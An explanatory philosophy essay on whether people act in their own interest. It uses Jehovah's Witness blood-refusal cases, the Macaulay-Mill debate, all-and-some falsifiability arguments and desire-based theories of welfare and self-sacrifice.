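# Do people act in their own interest? Self-interest, belief and bounded rationality

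## The claim and the four things it leaves open

Economists and psychologists often assume that people act in their own interest, and philosophers have long argued about the idea under the name of egoism. Self-interest means what is good for a person, which may differ from what she wants and from what she chooses. Observation can settle some versions of the claim that people pursue it. But the claim is not definitely true or false until someone specifies what counts as good for a person, and the same act can be self-interested under one specification but not under another.

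In February 2014 a woman of 63 was in a Newcastle hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, had fallen to 37; the normal range is 120 to 150. She was a Jehovah's Witness, a member of a Christian movement that reads the biblical command to "abstain from blood" as a ban on transfusion, and she told two doctors that she would not accept any blood products. They judged that she understood she could die as a result. The next day her condition worsened, and the doctors had to sedate and ventilate her. The hospital asked a court to confirm that it could lawfully go on withholding blood. The judge, Jackson (2014), agreed in *Newcastle Upon Tyne Hospitals Foundation Trust v LM*. The woman, whom he calls LM, died eight days after the hearing.

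Whether LM acted to her own benefit depends on what counts as a benefit, since the doctors and the judge agreed on every medical fact. Her doctors thought that blood would improve her chances, though she might die even with it, so on the medical measure she gave something up. Jackson would nonetheless have held, had LM left no valid decision of her own, that a transfusion was not in her "best interests", because her long-standing beliefs and values carried "determinative weight". That legal test takes account of the patient's wishes and beliefs, so the conclusion doesn't settle what was good for her in any deeper sense.

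### Four blanks

To say whether LM acted to her own benefit, we have to specify four things: the kind of benefit, the standard for judging it (the facts or her own beliefs), who benefits and over what period, and the context. The context covers the options open to her, how people describe those options, and what she knows when she chooses.

The same act can benefit a person in one way and harm them in another, and philosophers disagree about which kinds of benefit make a life go well. Rosa Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Spain, had refused transfusion in writing before surgeons in Madrid operated on her in June 2018. She bled heavily during the operation, they gave her three transfusions of red cells, and she survived. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) quotes her description of the transfusions as "like a rape of my person". The surgeons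 probably did her a great service if benefit means survival, but she reports a severe harm if it means peace of mind or control over her own body. Social standing is another kind of benefit. *Are there morally relevant differences between hymen restoration and bloodless treatment* describes how expelled Witnesses lose their old friends and relatives, and calls it understandable, up to a point, that someone would rather forgo a life-saving operation than live that way.

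The choice of standard matters even more in LM's case. Bock (2012) reports in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* that Witnesses believed they would live for ever, with God or on a new earth, provided that they obeyed God's commands. If that is true, a Witness who accepts a transfusion gains a few more years but loses everlasting life, and so ends up far worse off, whereas refusing one can mean dying for nothing if the belief is false. A person's belief-relative benefit is what would benefit them if their own beliefs were true.

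Belief-relative benefit can change while the medicine stays the same. In September 2026 the movement's Governing Body announced that each member may decide by conscience whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person. The Jehovah's Witnesses' press release, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, leaves the refusal of whole blood in place. A Witness with LM's ulcer could now take red cells without breaking with her religion, though the ulcer and the red cells would be the same as in 2014. Smith (2026) reports in *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* that this was the second revision of the year. After the March revision, which concerned a patient's own stored blood, Glover, Adkins and colleagues (2026) advised clinicians in *Reconsidering blood refusal* to ask Witnesses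 what they want now and not to infer it from old refusals.

The claim also leaves open who benefits, and when. An elder who had known LM since 1975 told the court that the prospect of a transfusion would have left her distraught, so refusing probably spared her some distress that week, but it also lowered her chance of being alive in March. On her beliefs, a much longer future depended on the same decision. LM had no known relatives, so her case is simpler than that of a mother of small children, who may leave them without a parent if she refuses blood. If we count the children's interests as part of "her own interest" without saying so, the verdict on her refusal can change. Any parent's sacrifice likewise starts to look self-interested once the self includes the family. American courts distinguish between refusing for oneself and refusing for a child. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute*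 (2026) recounts that a competent adult there may refuse blood for herself, but the state can step in when parents refuse life-saving blood for a child.

Context is the easiest of the four to overlook. Pindo Mulla agreed to travel about 240 kilometres to the Madrid hospital because she understood that doctors there could treat her without blood. She expected them to block the artery feeding a growth in her womb. Nobody told her that the surgeons meant to remove the womb, or that a judge had already authorised whatever treatment would save her life. She arrived fully conscious and did not produce her written refusal. An observer who knew only that much might conclude that she had changed her mind, but she didn't know what she was going along with. Her choice also matters under Witness doctrine. According to *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment*,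 Witnesses do not count a transfusion as a sin if doctors give it against the patient's will, so the same transfusion is spiritually dangerous to a patient who asks for it but not to one who has it forced on her.

### True, false and empty

Suppose that benefit means survival, that the medical facts are the standard, that the beneficiary is LM herself over the following month, and that her options were blood or no blood. Then the claim that she acted to her own benefit is false, even though the transfusion might have failed, because she turned down the option that gave her a better chance of living.

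If benefit instead means everlasting life, judged by her own beliefs and over unlimited time, the claim is true, provided that LM held the doctrine roughly as Bock describes it. She very likely did, since the elder testified that she fully subscribed to the faith's tenets, including the one on blood, and had taught them to others. But this shows only that refusing benefited her according to her beliefs, not that she refused *for the sake of* that benefit. She may have refused because she thought God had commanded it, and would have done the same without expecting a reward.

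One can also make the claim true of LM whatever she does, by defining benefit as getting what one most wants and inferring what she most wanted from what she did. She refused, so she most wanted to refuse, so she benefited. Had she accepted, the same reasoning would have proved that accepting benefited her. No behaviour could count against this version of the claim, and a doctor could not use it to predict what the next Witness with a bleeding ulcer will decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) argues more generally that if self-interest is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, then every intentional act is self-interested, and the theory that people pursue their own interest is trivially true.

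### Desires, preferences and utilities

LM's reasons for refusing depend on her desires, which philosophers divide into instrumental and ultimate. A person has an instrumental desire for something when she wants it as a means to something else, and an ultimate desire when she wants it for its own sake. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam rescues Jim from a burning building. She wants him to be safe, but the dispute is over whether she wants that for his sake or as a means to feeling like a hero or avoiding reproach. LM's desire to obey God would be instrumental if she obeyed in order to live for ever. If she wanted to obey for its own sake, the desire would be ultimate, and it would be hard to classify as either self-interest or concern for other people. *Psychological Egoism* allows that some desires may not be about anyone's welfare.

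A preference ranks one option above another. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement in the person's mind that helps explain her choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts this view with revealed preference, an approach popular among economists, on which a preference is only a pattern in the person's choices. Anyone who infers LM's greatest want from her refusal, and then uses that want to explain the refusal, has switched from one meaning to the other.

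Utility is a number attached to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Older writers used the word for pleasure or happiness, but in modern decision theory it need not measure either. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

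The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works this out for a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with her hands free has utility 10, and staying dry with an umbrella to lug about has utility 5. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected utility is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

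If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather, so she should take it. The gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 2, 8 and 4, which rank the outcomes in the same order, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should leave it. Theorists measure the gaps by asking people about gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain or a three-in-four chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

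Choices are coherent when a single ranking of the options could have produced them all. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is an exact test of this for purchases. As far as the court could tell, LM's choices were coherent, because the elder described her view of transfusion as consistent and she held to it when she knew that refusing one might kill her.

Coherent choices can still rest on bad beliefs. In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, Savulescu and Momeyer distinguish rational choice from rational belief, using Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood as their example. They argue that a patient may choose sensibly given her beliefs and still need help to think better about them. Bock replies that the Witnesses' beliefs have not been shown to be irrational, since only evidence from the afterlife or from God could be expected to change them. That may answer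 the charge that Witnesses ignore the evidence, but it concedes that ordinary evidence can't change their beliefs. Both sides can accept that LM's choices were coherent.

### Motive, duty and consistency

The claim that everyone acts in their own interest may be about people's motives, what they ought to do, or the pattern of their choices. People often present evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

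Psychological egoism, the claim about motives, holds that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. It implies that LM, whatever she told her doctors, ultimately refused blood for what she saw as her own good. The theory allows that she might help others as a means to that good. It also allows for weakness of will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A smoker who means to stop but lights another cigarette is still aiming at his own welfare, but doing it badly. The theory also doesn't imply that people are selfish in the everyday sense. Someone who takes a well-earned nap that bothers nobody is looking after himself, but nobody would call him selfish.

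Ethical egoism and rational egoism are claims about what people ought to do. Ethical egoism is the claim that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises her self-interest. Rational egoism is the same claim about what she has reason to do. An ethical egoist who thought the Witnesses' doctrine false might well say that LM ought to have accepted the blood. Her refusal would not be evidence against his theory, because a theory of how people should act doesn't predict how they will act.

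The claim about consistency requires only that a single ranking could account for all of a person's choices, whatever that ranking puts first. It is not a claim about the person's motives or duties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, expected utility theory does not require selfish preferences. A person may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or prefer dying himself over letting his child die. Someone who consistently acts on such preferences can maximise expected utility as strictly as a miser, so observing that a person maximises expected utility does not show whether he is selfish.

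A person can also be selfish without being consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Suppose she collects purely for her own enjoyment. She walks into a shop with A and pays ten cents to exchange it for C, another ten to exchange C for B, and another ten to exchange B for A. She now has the stamp she came in with and is thirty cents poorer. A dealer can keep this up only if she goes on paying regardless of what she has already lost, and a real collector might well stop after one round. But even one round of swaps is incompatible with any single ranking of the three stamps.

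## Why the claim is empty when no benefit is named

Few people set out to define a benefit as whatever a person most wanted. They usually arrive at that definition by a short argument that sounds like common sense:

1. Every voluntary act comes from the agent's own desire.
2. To act on a desire is to seek one's own satisfaction.
3. To seek one's own satisfaction is to seek one's own benefit.

It would follow that every voluntary act aims at the agent's own benefit. We could then conclude that LM refused blood in her own interest just from knowing that she refused on purpose, without knowing anything about her faith. The philosopher Joel Feinberg criticized a very similar argument in *Psychological Egoism* (1978), and his replies bear on all three premises.

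### Two meanings of "satisfaction"

The first premise is true only because of what its words mean. If a nurse had moved LM's hand to sign a consent form, the signing would not have been LM's voluntary act. Feinberg replies that a tautology cannot entail any fact about what people's motives are like. All of a person's motives are her own, but whether she is selfish depends on what they aim at. A woman who sends money to a stranger and a thief who steals it from the post both act on their own desires. The egoist has to show that all such desires are selfish, and the first premise doesn't help with that.

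The second premise depends on the word "satisfaction", which can mean either fulfilment, where the thing a person desired comes about, or a feeling of gratification. Feinberg points out that people often get what they wanted and feel little, or even feel worse. A desire can also be fulfilled after the person who had it has died. If a father wants his daughter to finish her degree but dies a year before she graduates, her graduation fulfils his desire without giving him any feeling of gratification.

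If satisfaction means fulfilment, the second premise is another tautology, because someone who acts on a desire is trying to get what she desires. If it means the feeling, the premise is a real psychological claim, but the usual evidence for it is weak. People tend to feel pleased when they get what they want, but that doesn't show that they wanted the feeling. Feinberg borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James: an ocean liner burns coal throughout an Atlantic crossing, but that is not the purpose of the voyage.

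Sometimes the pleasure is evidence against egoism. Feinberg retells a story, perhaps invented, in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to pull some piglets out of the mud while their mother squeals on the bank. Lincoln tells his companion that this was "the very essence of selfishness", since he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg replies that if Lincoln had cared nothing for the pigs, leaving them to drown would not have troubled him and saving them would have brought him no relief. His peace of mind depended on a desire for the pigs to be safe. This kind of argument goes back to Bishop Butler's sermons of 1726.

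This reply isn't conclusive. Perhaps Lincoln just wanted the noise to stop, as a man can want a car alarm to stop without caring about the car. But the coach was already climbing away from the noise when he called out to the driver, and he expected to be troubled for the rest of the day. The story at least shows that we can't tell what he wanted just from the fact that he felt better afterwards.

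Feinberg also argues that the claim that people desire *only* the feeling of satisfaction is incoherent. That feeling comes from getting something one desires. If a person desires only satisfaction, it must be the satisfaction of her desire for satisfaction, and so on without end. An egoist can avoid the regress by saying that people seek pleasant sensations, such as the taste of good food or the warmth of a bath. Feinberg accepts that experience can test this hypothesis, and he thinks experience refutes it. His counterexamples include the Christian martyrs who faced the lions.

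The third premise is plausible enough if satisfaction is a feeling, because feeling satisfied is probably good for people. It is much less plausible if satisfaction is the fulfilment of a desire. The daughter's degree is good for her, but it is hard to see what her dead father gains from it. Someone could insist that fulfilling a person's desire benefits that person by definition, a move the economist Amartya Sen named "definitional egoism". But then, as Feinberg notes, only an act with no motive at all, such as a sneeze, could be unselfish. The woman who sent money to a stranger and the thief who stole it would both be selfish, and we would need new words for the difference between them.

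So no single sense of "satisfaction" supports both the second and third premises. If it means fulfilment, the second premise is safe but the third is doubtful. If it means a feeling, the third is plausible but the second lacks support. The argument is persuasive because a reader tends to take each premise in whichever sense makes it plausible, without noticing that the sense has changed.

### Macaulay's dilemma

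Thomas Babington Macaulay, the essayist and historian, accused James Mill of this kind of switch in 1829. Mill, a follower of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, had tried in his *Essay on Government* (1820) to deduce the best form of government from human self-interest. He argued that people need government because they are inclined to plunder each other, and that a king or an aristocracy with unchecked power will therefore plunder everyone else. He concluded that power is safe only with representatives whom the people elect for short terms.

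In *Miscellaneous Writings, vol. 1* (Online Library of Liberty), Macaulay presents Mill with a dilemma. The first possibility is that "self-interest" covers every motive a person might have. The principle that men always act from self-interest is then true, but it means only that "men, if they can, will do as they choose". A man who goes without dinner to add a shilling to a fortune, one who runs into debt to give balls, one who kills his father for his old clothes and one who risks his life to save an enemy all act from self-interest in this sense, so we learn nothing about any of them from being told that they do.

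Macaulay adds that we can work out what a man took his interest to be once we have seen what he does, but we can't reliably predict what he will do from what we take his interest to be. A theory of government needs to make such predictions, since its purpose is to forecast how rulers will behave before anyone gives them power.

If "self-interest" instead leaves out even one motive that can move a human being, the principle has some content, but Macaulay thinks it is false, because somebody will act on that motive. He says the same dilemma arises for "happiness", "pleasure" and "objects of desire", so swapping one of these terms for another doesn't help.

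Macaulay charges that Mill uses both senses in turn in the *Essay*. Mill begins with the maxim that men will take the objects of their desire if they can. Nobody can deny this, since an object of desire is just a thing that a man will take if he can. Mill then reasons as if people had only desires that plunder and oppression alone can satisfy, and so easily reaches alarming conclusions about kings. But kings also enjoy being admired and dislike being hated, and Mill leaves those motives out. Macaulay compares this to "putting all the weights into one of the scales".

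At the end of the *Essay*, Mill relied on one of the motives he had left out. Critics of universal suffrage said that ordinary people did not understand their own interests. Mill answered that they would follow the advice and example of the middle rank, whose opinions they think it an honour to adopt. Macaulay replied that this ruins Mill's theory whether or not the two groups have the same interest. If they do, the middle rank could govern alone, which Mill had ruled out. If they don't, either the people will act against their own interest by following the advice, or the middle rank will act against its own by giving good advice.

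The *Westminster Review* defended Mill. Macaulay believed that Bentham had written the defence, but the Online Library of Liberty's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government* attributes it to T. Perronet Thompson. The reviewer admitted that not everyone uses power as badly as he dares, but his best point was that it would be foolish to trust absolute rulers because of a few good ones.

Macaulay answered that whether an exception defeats a rule depends on how we arrived at the rule. We expect warm Augusts from experience, so one August snowfall hardly changes what we expect next year. But Pythagoras's theorem is proved from first principles, and a single right-angled triangle that broke it would force us to give it up. Mill had offered his conclusion as a proof, and he had supplied the exception himself when he wrote that the Danes under their absolute king were as well governed as any people in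 Europe.

The reviewer also argued that a ruler's wish for a good name is no check on him, because nobody cares about the opinion of people he habitually wrongs. Macaulay objected that this assumes what Mill had to prove, namely that rulers will wrong the people. His counterexample was Louis XV, who put up with his subjects' contempt for years but was nearly driven mad by a rumour that he bathed in human blood.

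Finally, the reviewer asked what else a theory of government could rest on, if not human nature. The reviewer's example was the magistrates at Bow Street, London's police office, who knew that many men were inclined to steal and whose job was to catch them. Macaulay agreed that many men were so inclined, but said a sensible magistrate would find out where and when thefts happen. He compared Mill to a magistrate who declares every man a thief and has the Duke of Wellington watched in case he takes a handkerchief.

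Macaulay probably won the argument about Mill's proof, but the second half of his dilemma defeats a narrow claim only if that claim is supposed to hold without exception. "Rulers whom nobody can remove usually enrich themselves" isn't a truism, because it names a benefit and a setting, and one honest king doesn't refute it. Macaulay could accept such a claim, since he granted that exceptions do not destroy the authority of a rule. He showed that no claim can have both the certainty of the broad version and the content of the narrow one.

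James Mill published his own reply in 1835, but his son ended up closer to Macaulay than one might expect. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill treated the attempt to do politics like geometry as an error, though one peculiar to "thinking and studious minds". He accepted that rulers' private interest is a powerful force and constantly at work, but held that it does not sufficiently explain a large part of what they do.

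### The order of "every" and "some"

The claim can also lose its content through the order of its words. Compare two sentences:

- For every act, there is some benefit that the agent seeks in it.
- There is some benefit that the agent seeks in every act.

The first sentence allows a different benefit for each act, while the second requires the same one throughout. If S(b, a) means "the agent seeks benefit b in act a", the first is ∀a ∃b S(b, a) and the second is ∃b ∀a S(b, a), where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". The second implies the first, but not the reverse. Similarly, every metal has a melting point, but it doesn't follow that all metals melt at the same temperature. People who defend universal self-interest often go through cases, arguing that one act was done for money, another for reputation and a third for a clear conscience. Even if they are right about every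 case, they have supported only the first sentence.

*Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) develops an example from the economist Herbert Simon that shows how much the order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Suppose that x is 1, 2 and 3 in three observations, while y is 2, 4 and 7. The theory that there is one number k such that y = kx for every observation is false, because k would have to be 2 in the first two observations and 7/3 in the third. If the order is swapped, the theory becomes that for every observation there is some number k such that y = kx. This is true of the same data, with k equal to 2, 2 and 7/3, and it would be true of any other data in which x is never zero. Finding a new benefit behind each new act is much like choosing a new k for each observation.

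In the 1950s the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called statements of the form "for every this there is some that" "all-and-some" statements. One example is "for every metal there is some acid that dissolves it". Nobody can verify this if the supply of metals is unlimited, because there is always another one to check. Watkins argued that nobody can refute it either, because a metal that survives every acid in the laboratory might still dissolve in one that nobody has tried. The statement becomes testable if the "some" is restricted, for instance to an acid in the next room. Naming a particular benefit restricts the self-interest claim in the same way.

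The economist Lawrence Boland applied this idea to economics in 1981. His *Principles of Economics* (1992) argues that the basic assumption of mainstream theory is "For all decision-makers there is something they maximize". To maximise something is to choose the option that offers the most of it. If a critic claims to have found a consumer who maximises nothing, the economist can reply that the consumer may be maximising something the critic hasn't thought of, and the critic cannot rule this out.

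Boland denies that this makes the assumption a tautology. "I am here or I am not here" is a tautology because we can't conceive of it being false. We can conceive of a consumer who maximises nothing, so the assumption might well be false, even though nobody could prove that it is. Boland calls it metaphysical, meaning that economists treat it as beyond question and look for explanations that fit it.

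This seems right if "something they maximize" refers to an aim that people really have. It is wrong if the economist infers the "something" from whatever they chose, because then no conceivable consumer could fail to maximise it, and saying that consumers do so only repeats Macaulay's truism. Boland's sentence doesn't make clear which he means.

Mongin's objection is that Boland's sentence becomes refutable once we spell it out the way economists do. In their theory, the thing each consumer maximises is a utility function that covers all of the options and stays the same from one choice to the next. In full, the assumption is that for every consumer there is some function V such that, for any two options, V is at least as high for the first as for the second exactly when the consumer regards the first as at least as good. Suppose we fix three options, a, b and c, and take a consumer's choices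 to show how she ranks them. She strictly prefers a to b, regards b as at least as good as c, and regards c as at least as good as a. Then V would have to satisfy

V(a) > V(b), V(b) ≥ V(c) and V(c) ≥ V(a).

Together these inequalities imply V(a) > V(a), which is impossible. So no such function exists, and the three choices refute the assumption for this consumer. The stamp collector whose choices form a cycle is an example.

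Watkins's reasoning fails here because simple arithmetic rules out all the possible functions at once, so we don't have to test them one at a time, as we would with acids. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, make the same point with an absurd claim about baldness. The claim is that everyone brought up outside a clinic breathed, as a baby, some air pollutant that makes anyone exposed to it so young completely bald by 25. It has the all-and-some form, but any 30-year-old with hair and an ordinary childhood refutes it. We don't need to know which pollutant is responsible, because every candidate would have the same visible effect. The self-interest claim has no such visible consequence when it allows any benefit at all, because whatever a person does, some benefit would account for it.

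Boland concedes much of this in a note to his book, saying that a more complete statement of the assumption may be refutable and referring the reader to Mongin. To that extent, he and Mongin are arguing about different statements of the assumption. Boylan and O'Gorman's position is harder to reconcile with either, because in *The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (1987) they reject both Boland's all-and-some analysis and Mongin's claim of falsifiability.

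Dasgupta and colleagues think that Boland is wrong about the logic, but they agree that nobody can test maximisation on its own. An observer can't know what the chooser counts as the same option, so another description of the options might always remove the cycle. They admit that every test of a hypothesis has this problem, because it relies on other assumptions that might be at fault instead. If so, maximisation may be no less testable than most scientific hypotheses, provided that someone fixes the description of the options in advance.

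Mongin's test works without naming any benefit, but it tests only whether people maximise something, not whether they act in their own interest. The economist Bruce Caldwell had argued that maximisation is untestable because it doesn't specify what people maximise. For all anyone can tell, he said, it might be "glitch". Dasgupta and colleagues reply, correctly, that the test is only whether a single ranking fits the choices. But a consistent altruist passes that test as easily as a miser, so the claim about self-interest is still empty until we say what would benefit the person.

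### What a truism is good for

The truism can still be useful. Macaulay, writing about Bentham's principle of the greatest happiness, compared such principles to the printed forms that law stationers sell, with blanks for the names and circumstances. "It is on the filling up that everything depends", he wrote. He meant it as an insult, but a blank form does remind people what they have to find out. Boland describes economists as using maximisation in roughly this way. When someone makes a puzzling choice, they assume that the person was maximising something and try to find out what it was. Sometimes they find a motive or a constraint that they can check independently.

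The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed much more for a principle of this kind. In *Human Action* (1949) he starts from the axiom that people act purposefully, by which he means that they try to replace a less satisfactory state of affairs with a more satisfactory one. He held that we know this a priori, by reflecting on what action is, and that no experience could overturn it. He answered the charge of tautology by arguing that the theorems of geometry are also implicit in its axioms, but people still learn something by deriving them.

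That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks tautologies never teach us anything. But we can use Pythagoras's theorem to calculate the diagonal of a field only if somebody has checked that the corner is square, and applying the action axiom also requires empirical assumptions. Mises himself added some, for example that people find labour unpleasant, which he regarded as something we learn from experience. He also did not think the axiom implies that people are selfish, because he allowed that other people's troubles may bother someone more than her own. His axiom is close to the first premise of the popular argument, but he did not use it to reach that argument's conclusion.

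Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, defends the tautology on more modest grounds. In *Rational Decisions* (2009) he treats utilities as a way of recording choices. On this view, we give an option a higher number because someone chose it, so it is a mistake to say that she chose it because it had more utility for her. If people's choices are consistent, it follows by definition that they maximise utility. Binmore doesn't claim that we can learn anything about their motives from this.

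Recording a person's choices as utilities is useful because we can combine the utilities to predict choices we have not observed. For the traveller, Bangkok's utility was three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, so if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. A gamble that gives her a four-in-five chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.8, so we predict that she will choose it over Bangkok. This prediction follows from the definition of utility only if we also assume that her tastes have stayed the same and that she is coherent about gambles. If she chooses Bangkok, at least one of those assumptions is false.

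## What counts as a benefit to a person

To test whether people act in their own interest, we need a view of what is good for a person. Philosophers call such a view a theory of welfare, and the main theories fall into three families.

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, and pain the only thing bad in itself. On this view, money and health benefit her only by bringing more pleasure or less pain. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* defines desire theory as the view that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. A person gets what she wants, in this sense, when her desire is fulfilled, even if she feels no gratification. Most desire theorists add that fulfilling a stronger desire is a greater benefit. Objective list theorists hold that some things, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person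 whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

The three theories often agree, because people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. They can disagree when someone gives up a great deal for others. Suppose a grenade lands in a trench where a 24-year-old soldier is sitting with four comrades. He has time to get round the corner and live, but the other four would then die. Knowing this, he throws himself on the grenade and dies, and the other four survive.

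His life up to that moment is the same either way, so a hedonist compares a second or two of pain with the fifty years he might have had. If those years would have held more pleasure than pain, he gave up a lot, and his act was a sacrifice. If guilt would have made him miserable for the rest of his life, dying was better for him and he sacrificed nothing. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) likewise accepts that someone makes no sacrifice by giving to charity if she would feel so guilty for not giving that she is better off giving. He adds that she may still deserve praise for her generosity.

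On most objective lists, the soldier loses decades of friendship and achievement. But some lists include moral virtue, and his act was about as virtuous as an act can be. On those lists, whether he made a sacrifice depends on whether one brave act was better for him than fifty ordinary years would have been. Aristotle thought it could be, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes people who die for others as choosing a great good for themselves.

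The desire theory is harder to apply. At that moment the soldier wanted his comrades to live more than he wanted anything else, and they lived, so he may seem to have benefited.

### Overvold's puzzle

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that one popular form of the desire theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. On this form, which the philosopher Richard Brandt had defended, a person's self-interest is whatever he would most want, all things considered, if he had complete information. Overvold sets three conditions for self-sacrifice, which Erasmo (2021), in *Self-sacrifice*, quotes in shortened form. The agent must expect the loss, he must act voluntarily, and he must have had an alternative that was more in his interest, both as he expected things to go and as they would in fact have gone. Applied to the soldier, the argument runs:

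1. He acted voluntarily, so he did what he most wanted to do.
2. He knew what would happen, so more information would not have changed what he most wanted.
3. What a person would most want with full information is what is most in his interest.
4. So throwing himself on the grenade was most in his interest.
5. An act is a sacrifice only if some alternative would have been more in the agent's interest.
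6. So the soldier sacrificed nothing.

The same argument applies to any other voluntary and informed act, so if premise 3 is true, nobody can knowingly sacrifice his own interest. Overvold concluded that premise 3 is false, and Brandt came to agree with him. Brandt took it for granted that people can sacrifice themselves, and gave up the theory that implied otherwise. Erasmo is therefore wrong to list him among authors who hold that genuine self-sacrifice does not exist.

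Someone might instead object to premise 1 by saying that the soldier didn't want to do it at all, and did it because he thought it was his duty. Overvold answers that he uses "want" broadly enough to cover any motive, including a sense of duty. That protects premise 1 but makes premise 3 much harder to believe, since premise 3 now implies that acting on your strongest motive is good for you, whatever that motive is.

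### Restricting the desires

Overvold wanted to keep the desire theory but exclude some desires. He proposed that a desire counts towards a person's interest only if the thing desired requires that person to exist when it happens. The soldier's desire to marry counts because he must exist to marry, but his desire that his comrades live does not, because they can live without him. Without that desire, he would have run round the corner, so running was in his interest and staying was a sacrifice. The rule also explains why a father who dies before his daughter graduates gains nothing from her degree.

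Heathwood objects that Overvold's rule leaves out too many desires. Suppose someone wants above all for her team to win tonight, and it does. Things surely went well for her in at least that respect, though the team could have won even if she had never existed. The rule may also let in too many desires. The soldier might want to be the one who saves his comrades, which he can't be without existing. This desire would count, so saving them might again be in his interest, although wanting to do it himself hardly makes him less generous.

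Another restriction, proposed by Heathwood (2019) in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and counts only genuine attraction as relevant to welfare. Someone who drags herself to a meeting out of duty is disposed to go but isn't attracted to being there, so getting there doesn't benefit her. On this view, a soldier who acts purely from duty doesn't benefit from getting what he wants, but one who loves his comrades still counts as benefiting from their survival because he is genuinely attracted to it.

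### Adding up a life's desires

Heathwood's main reply to Overvold distinguishes two ways to rank the lives open to a person, without excluding any desires. One ranks them by what the person prefers at the moment of choice. The other adds up the desires satisfied in each life and subtracts those frustrated. Premise 3 belongs to the theory that ranks lives by present preference, so a desire theorist who adds up satisfactions can reject it.

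The two rankings can differ, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the soldier's desire for his comrades to live has a strength of 50, and his desire to go on living has a strength of 40. If he dies, the first is satisfied and the second frustrated, for a total of 50 − 40 = 10. If he runs, the total is 40 − 50 = −10. But running also gives him fifty more years, in which grief might subtract 100 and other satisfied desires add 400, bringing his total to −10 − 100 + 400 = 290. He prefers to save his comrades because that desire is stronger, but running would have been much better for him.

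This reply assumes that a person can know that one life would satisfy their desires better and still prefer another. Heathwood defends the assumption with a story in which an evil genius offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In one, she lives in decadence and wants to, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she has no desire for them to. She can see that the decadent life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she can't bring herself to choose it.

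So a desire theorist can recognise self-sacrifice, at least where most of the loss lies in the future. Heathwood also considers a loss confined to the present. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but she helps at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. If she stays all evening, it may seem that she must want to be there most, and so that the soup kitchen satisfies her desires better than dancing would. Heathwood replies that we have to count the desires she would have had at the disco, where she would soon have wanted the song she was hearing and the drink she was sipping. If she would instead have spent the night there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he thinks it is no longer very intuitive that she gave anything up.

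Measuring benefit by adding up a person's desires is less plausible for a prisoner who endures an hour of torture to protect a friend, then recovers completely, than it is for someone's Friday night. The prisoner wants her friend to be safe more than she wants the pain to stop, and if she had talked, she would have spent the hour wishing she hadn't. By this measure, silence was better for her even during that hour. Most people would say she made a sacrifice, and a hedonist can easily agree with them.

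Still, Heathwood's distinction shows that a person's welfare can depend on her desires without every choice she makes benefiting her. Every choice would benefit her only if her preference at the moment of choice determined what is good for her.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Economists have often come close to defining a person's interest as whatever she chooses. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) described how this happens. An economist sees a woman choose x when she could have had y, and infers that she prefers x. He assigns x a higher utility than y, then treats her utility as her interest. Because each step is a matter of definition, she can fail to pursue her interest only by choosing inconsistently, and a saint is as much an egoist as a miser. Sen called this "definitional egoism". Binmore also infers preferences from choices and assigns utilities to match, but he does not claim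 that utility measures anyone's interest.

Sen thought this way of speaking hides the difference between sympathy and commitment as motives. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy, because their suffering directly lowers your own welfare. Commitment means thinking the torture is wrong and being ready to do something to stop it, even though knowing about it does not make you feel worse off. Sen regarded action based on sympathy as "in an important sense egoistic", because helping someone can relieve your own distress. A committed person chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than some alternative.

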